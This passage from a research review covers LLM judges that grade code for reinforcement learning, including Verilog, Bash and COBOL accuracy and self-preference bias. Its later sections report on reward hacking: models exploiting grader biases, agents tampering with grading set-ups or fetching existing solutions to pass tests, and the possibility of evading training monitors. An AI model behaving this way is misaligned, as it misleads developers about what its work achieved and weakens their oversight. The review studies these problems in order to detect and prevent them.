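Reviewers sometimes reached the correct verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a module that had a faulty reset, but their reviews flagged a legal SystemVerilog construct as the error and never mentioned the reset. Although the verdict would still produce the right reward, a coding model that revised its program in response to the criticism would change the wrong line.

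Whether the verdict or the reasoning came first made a large difference to weaker models. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the circuit's behaviour before giving a verdict, it rejected 19.3% of the correct modules instead of 58.8%. It also accepted 8.8% of the buggy ones instead of 1.8%, but its reward gap still rose from 0.39 to 0.72. Asking for the same tracing after the verdict didn't help. Neither did a majority vote of five answers from one model, because the five nearly always agreed. A coding model can learn to exploit systematic errors like these.

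These errors seem to depend more on the choice of model than on Verilog. Claude Haiku 5.5 did very well. The older models in Jin and Chen's study also rejected a lot of correct Python, while the current models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* rejected little correct Python or Java. Mahmud didn't test the twelve models on equally difficult Python, so we can't tell how much of the 59% is due to the language.

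Even the best results may overstate the models' ability, because the modules have at most 134 lines and 97 of the 114 designs come from a public benchmark whose solutions may be in the models' training data. Mahmud removed six further pairs in which the "buggy" module failed only because of how the simulator handles timing. These pairs had accounted for half of the apparent missed bugs.

### Bash, where tests are hard to run

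Many command-line scripts on Linux are written in Bash. Models have been trained on plenty of it, but testing it is awkward because a script can change the machine it runs on and its result may depend on the machine's state. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin, 2025) therefore tests two ways of judging scripts without running them. In the first, a model lists what the task requires, describes what the script does, and checks each against the other. In the second, it rewrites the script as pseudocode, a plain-language outline of the steps, and compares that with the requirements.

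Vo and colleagues compared the verdicts with real test results on 150 tasks. Both methods typically did better than ICE-Score, an earlier way of prompting a judge, by up to 8%. All the scripts were in Bash and came from one model, IBM's Granite 34B, so the result doesn't show whether Bash is harder to judge than Python.

The judge's comments also helped models repair their scripts. On 50 system administration tasks, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 52% of the time without feedback, 64% after reviewing its own work and 76% with the judge's feedback. On the other two sets of 50 tasks, feedback raised the three models' success rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points, or one to three tasks.

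### COBOL, where knowledge is scarce

COBOL is a business language from 1959 that many banks still depend on. Much of the code is private, public test suites are rare, and companies often leave their conventions undocumented. *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 COBOL programs with deliberate errors. The judges, which IBM uses in its own work, found about 45% to 63% of the errors. They often failed to notice when something was missing, such as a check that a file had opened properly. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) adds that judges often lack knowledge of CICS, the IBM software that handles transactions for many COBOL programs.

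The IBM team then wrote a checker with rules for more than 30 common mistakes and added its findings to the judge's prompt. Detection rose to between 48% and 74%. But the judges missed more of the problems the checker hadn't flagged, and with the hints they reported only 45% to 70% of the problems they had found without them.

These percentages are hard to compare with results for other languages. The researchers didn't know the true number of errors, so they counted those that either the judge or the checker found. Leaving out errors that both missed makes the judges look better, but the checker looks for mistakes that judges tend to miss, which makes them look worse. Even so, a judge that misses a third or more of the known errors is a poor basis for a reward, and the best reviewers of Verilog did far better.

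There appear to be no comparable tests of graders for R, Lua or proof languages such as Lean. Since Lean checks proofs itself, a grader would mainly have to judge whether the theorem states what the user wanted.

### Using one grader for several languages

A grader that is stricter with some languages than others does little harm in GRPO if it is equally strict with every program in the same language, because GRPO compares attempts within a group, and these are usually all in one language. But when the user leaves the choice of language open, a group can contain several languages. If the grader then gives Python programs higher scores than equally good Rust programs, training will push the coding model towards Python.

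Filtering is more sensitive to such differences. If a developer used GPT-4.1 to filter 1,000 correct Verilog modules like Mahmud's, about 410 would remain with the verdict-first prompt and about 810 with the reasoning-first prompt. A grader that is harsher on one language therefore removes more examples of that language from the training set, and that may be the language in which the coding model most needs practice.

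Before relying on a grader in a new language, a developer can test it on programs of known quality. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) do this for COBOL without human labels in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts*. They produce three answers of decreasing quality to each task, for example by inserting realistic errors, and measure how often a grader gives the better of two answers the higher score, counting ties as mistakes. Choosing the best combination of model and prompt raised this share from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some tasks.

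Such tests are probably too easy, because other models first discard any set of answers whose order they can't confirm. Inserted errors are also easier to spot than real ones. On the same 42 Verilog designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 chances to catch a real bug and 9 of 504 to catch an inserted one. A developer who can find even a few dozen real mistakes in the new language should include them in the test.

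## What happens when a model is trained hard against its grader

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task. Any grader wrongly accepts some faulty programs, but in reward hacking the coding model has learned to produce the kind of program that the grader wrongly accepts. The model can learn this without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earned a high score. A grader that is accurate on today's code can therefore fail on code from a model trained to score well with that grader.

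*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is anything the judge consistently overrates, such as length or a confident statement that the answer is correct. The argument that training will exploit it has four steps:

1. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whichever part of the formula the score came from.
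2. Noise changes from one grading to the next, so the coding model can't learn to produce it. Bias is repeatable, so the model can.
3. Early in training, writing better code may be the easiest way to score higher. Once the remaining faults are hard to fix, adding whatever the judge overrates becomes easier.
4. The grader then makes more mistakes on the coding model's new code, although the grader itself hasn't changed.

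The third step is the least certain, because the coding model has to come across the flaw during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak tests did little lasting harm because the model never learned to exploit their gaps. A grader may make more errors during training than it did when measured beforehand, but it won't necessarily fail.

Experiments outside coding show that training a model against a grader can raise its scores without making its answers more correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the open model Gemma-3-12B solved school maths problems and also judged the solutions. In three of five training runs, the share of solutions it judged correct rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, with no measurable change in accuracy. The share of wrong solutions it accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found the same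 inflation when the judge was a separate, unchanging model. It also found that, within one model family, weaker judges were gamed faster.

A better judge narrows the gap between judged and actual improvement. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares judges for training agents that operate ordinary computer programs, where fixed rules can check the result. Training with CUAJudge raised the judged success rate by 30.1 points but the rule-based rate by only 5.1. Training with the paper's own judge raised the two rates by 13.7 and 9.5 points.

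### Updating the grader

A developer can update the grader during training by collecting the coding model's latest answers, finding the ones the grader misjudges and correcting it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, a method for web agents that trains the reward model on the agent's current attempts. Rubrics need updating too, since *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fixed ones become outdated as the trained model changes.

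Updating the grader works only if the developer can find its mistakes without relying on that same grader, and makes the update before the coding model has learned much from them. The survey still lists robustness under sustained training as an open problem.

*The Verification Horizon* mainly recommends updating the grader as the coding model develops. It says a grader should be scalable enough for training, faithful to what the user wanted, and robust, meaning that its verdicts remain reliable when a model is trained against them. It argues that most graders meet only two of these criteria. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what the user wanted. Judges are scalable and can consider much more, but a coding model can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but can't read enough code.

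This classification is a useful guide, but the paper doesn't support it with measurements, and parts of it are doubtful. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made it easier for faulty programs to get past the students, so people aren't always robust graders, although those students weren't experts. In the paper's own experiments, a coding model also got round tests on a large scale.

The Qwen Team goes further and calls reward hacking inevitable under sustained training on an imperfect objective. It cites Rice's theorem to argue that no perfect grader exists. The theorem implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves as required. But it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs or show how soon a coding model will find a grader's flaws, so the experiments are better evidence.

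### Checking the tests before training

The tests used in training, like some in SWE-bench Verified, can require something the task never mentions. One of the Qwen Team's examples is a test that rejects a correctly spelled message because it checks for a version with a typo.

The team built an agent to find such tasks. It explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the task description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. On tasks that people had labelled, the agent's F1 scores were 91 to 95 for clarity but only 75 to 81 for the match between task and tests. Judging the match is harder because the agent has to work out what the tests cover. It did best when it was also given labelled examples and the original fix.

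Even with these errors, the agent was a useful filter. Reinforcement learning on the tasks it approved improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Poor tasks were also much more common among those that no attempt had solved, so a task that looks hard may be broken.

In *SPECGUARD*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) tested a more formal way of finding mismatches between a task's description and its tests. One agent writes a formal specification from the description and the code, without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests, and the proof checker Lean then checks whether the specification and the tests conflict. They tried this system on existing tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the description. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1% of the altered tasks, compared with 39.8% for a judge using the same model.

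That comparison makes the formal method look better than it is, because the method returned no verdict in another 34.9% of cases. It therefore detected about 57% of the conflicts, slightly fewer than the judge's 60%, and it raised more false alarms on unaltered tasks (6.0% against 2.3%). Its advantage is that it usually returns no verdict when it can't tell, so a developer can send those tasks to a person. Many of its detections also come with a proof, although the proof is only as reliable as the translation of the task into Lean.

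### Monitoring how the model passes

Even good tests examine only the finished code, so an agent may pass them by finding an existing solution, interfering with the tests or the grading set-up, or fitting its code to the examples it can see. The Qwen Team had already prevented some of this, for example by removing later changes from each project's history. It then reviewed how a version of Qwen-Turbo worked during training.

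Overall, 60.0% of the attempts passed. The pass rate was only 41.5% for attempts that interfered with the grading set-up, but 72.3% for those that retrieved an existing solution. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved a solution, but reinforcement learning should make a successful habit more common. These figures are correlations, and an agent may be more likely to try some shortcuts on tasks it finds hard.

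The team therefore added a monitor to the training run. It checks the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, against a list of suspicious patterns, and lowers the reward when it finds a match. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent updates the list, as the paper recommends, by reading a sample of new attempts and adding any recurring shortcut.

The table compares training with and without the monitor. A clean success passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a shortcut success passes them but triggers it.

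| Benchmark | Clean successes, without → with | Shortcut successes, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% |

The ordinary test score, which counts both clean successes and those that came from shortcuts, averaged 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although two fifths of its successes came from shortcuts. Late in that model's training, the pass rate could stay high while clean successes fell sharply.

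Training penalised the model for triggering the same monitor that classifies results as clean, so some of the 60.5% may be shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect. The reviewing agent reduces this risk but may miss the same shortcuts. An audit by people, or by a monitor not used in training, would give a better estimate.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four language models as detectors of reward hacking on 1,577 coding answers. The models caught between 67% and 87% of the cases and wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 11% of honest answers. Those rates come from a fixed set of answers and may not hold during training, because a coding model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it might learn to evade detection while still taking the shortcut.

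### Judging a web page by using it

Web pages can't be graded by a simple pass or fail, because they also have to look right and respond properly. The Qwen Team first tried static judges, which look at screenshots, with or without the source code. With a rubric averaging 26 items per task, these judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91). But when comparing two pages, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may explain part of that gap, but the low agreement is a concern for reinforcement learning, which depends on comparing individual answers.

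The team then built a judge that operates the page. A model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, a live browser carries them out, and the judge scores the recording and the source code against the rubric.

In reinforcement learning, the static judges rewarded longer code, so the coding model learned to add more and more styling and scripting. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the model scored higher on test tasks. Both kinds of judge read the source code, but the interactive judge also sees a recording of the code running, which extra lines that do nothing don't improve. This probably explains the difference. When the team used the interactive judge to pick training examples, scores in a separate evaluation rose from 78 to 84, which is reassuring because people did the grading.

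Real users also judge software by using it, and the paper calls them the most faithful graders. The team collected 125,528 sessions in which its company's engineers used a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of users' replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since satisfied users usually move on to the next request.

The team trained the coding model directly on the labelled stretches, because the model might have learned to exploit a reward model trained on these reactions. It solved 28.1% of the tasks on an internal software engineering benchmark, compared with 14.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the training signal still depended partly on an AI's interpretation, because a language model, Qwen-Plus, had inferred the labels from the users' replies. Users can also approve code whose faults appear only later.

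### When the coding model and grader are related

Developers often use the same base model to write and grade code. The grader may then overlook a fault for the same reason that the coding model made it, or it may prefer code from its own base model over a better program.

Limited evidence suggests that models share blind spots with the reviewers built on them. OpenAI's reviewer found a smaller share of known issues in code written by its own underlying model than in human-written code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) had models review 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and then seeded with 150 errors. The findings from two Claude reviews together matched 42.7% of the errors, while those from one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review matched 56.7%.

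GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, because the mixed pair was not significantly ahead of two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the code alone, Claude did better than GPT-5.4. Claude had also planted the errors, so they weren't faults it had overlooked while writing. A direct test would use natural bugs and compare graders of equal ability.

A model's preference for its own answers is easier to measure. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others on tasks that included short Python problems with tests. Strong models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were better. But when a large model's program was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own in roughly 50% to 75% of cases.

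That figure exaggerates the bias, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to judge answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measuring how much less often the judge chose the replacement. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong programs 25.8% of its vote on average, but only 10.3 points of that was extra preference for its own work. On the Python problems, the extra preference was 1 point or less for five of the eleven models and between 6.5 and 10.3 points for the other six.

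Two other studies found little or no self-preference. Crupi and colleagues tested eight older judges on Java, and only GPT-4-turbo detectably favoured its own code, by a negligible amount. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude and GPT judges labelled reward hacking in 1,258 agent runs and showed no clear leniency towards models from their own families.

A larger bias appears when a model grades code in the same conversation in which it wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write patches and rate them. In a fresh conversation, a passing patch outscored a failing one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one turn. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure patches. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little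 effect.

Moving the code to a fresh conversation removes this bias, but more reasoning does not. For ordinary self-preference, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict helped, but Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent once they applied their control.

Self-preference should do little harm in GRPO, where all the attempts come from the same coding model, unless some attempts resemble the grader's own style more than others. It matters more when a developer builds preference pairs from several models' answers.

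Using a grader from another model family seems sensible, but it shouldn't be the only precaution. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, solutions from models that had learned to fool a Gemma judge also fooled a Qwen judge, which accepted 62% to 64% of the wrong ones, up from 35%. When the Qwen judge had to solve each problem before seeing the solution, it accepted at most 1% of the wrong ones. Training with that kind of judge prevented the inflation in all three runs. The nearest equivalent for code is to have the grader write down the required behaviour before it reads the program, but nobody appears to have tested whether this works as well as solving the problem first does for maths.

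### Which qualities have an outside check

Efficiency has the most reliable check, because measured running time doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. Tests can show that a judge was wrong about correctness, and attacks on the code can show that it was wrong about security, although a coding model can learn to get around the tests.

Maintainability is hard to check directly during training. If a coding model learned to write code that only looked maintainable, its scores would rise just as they would if the code had really improved. A developer can limit this risk by giving maintainability a small, capped share of the reward. They can also check the scores during training by having maintainers or a separate agent make real changes to a sample of the code.
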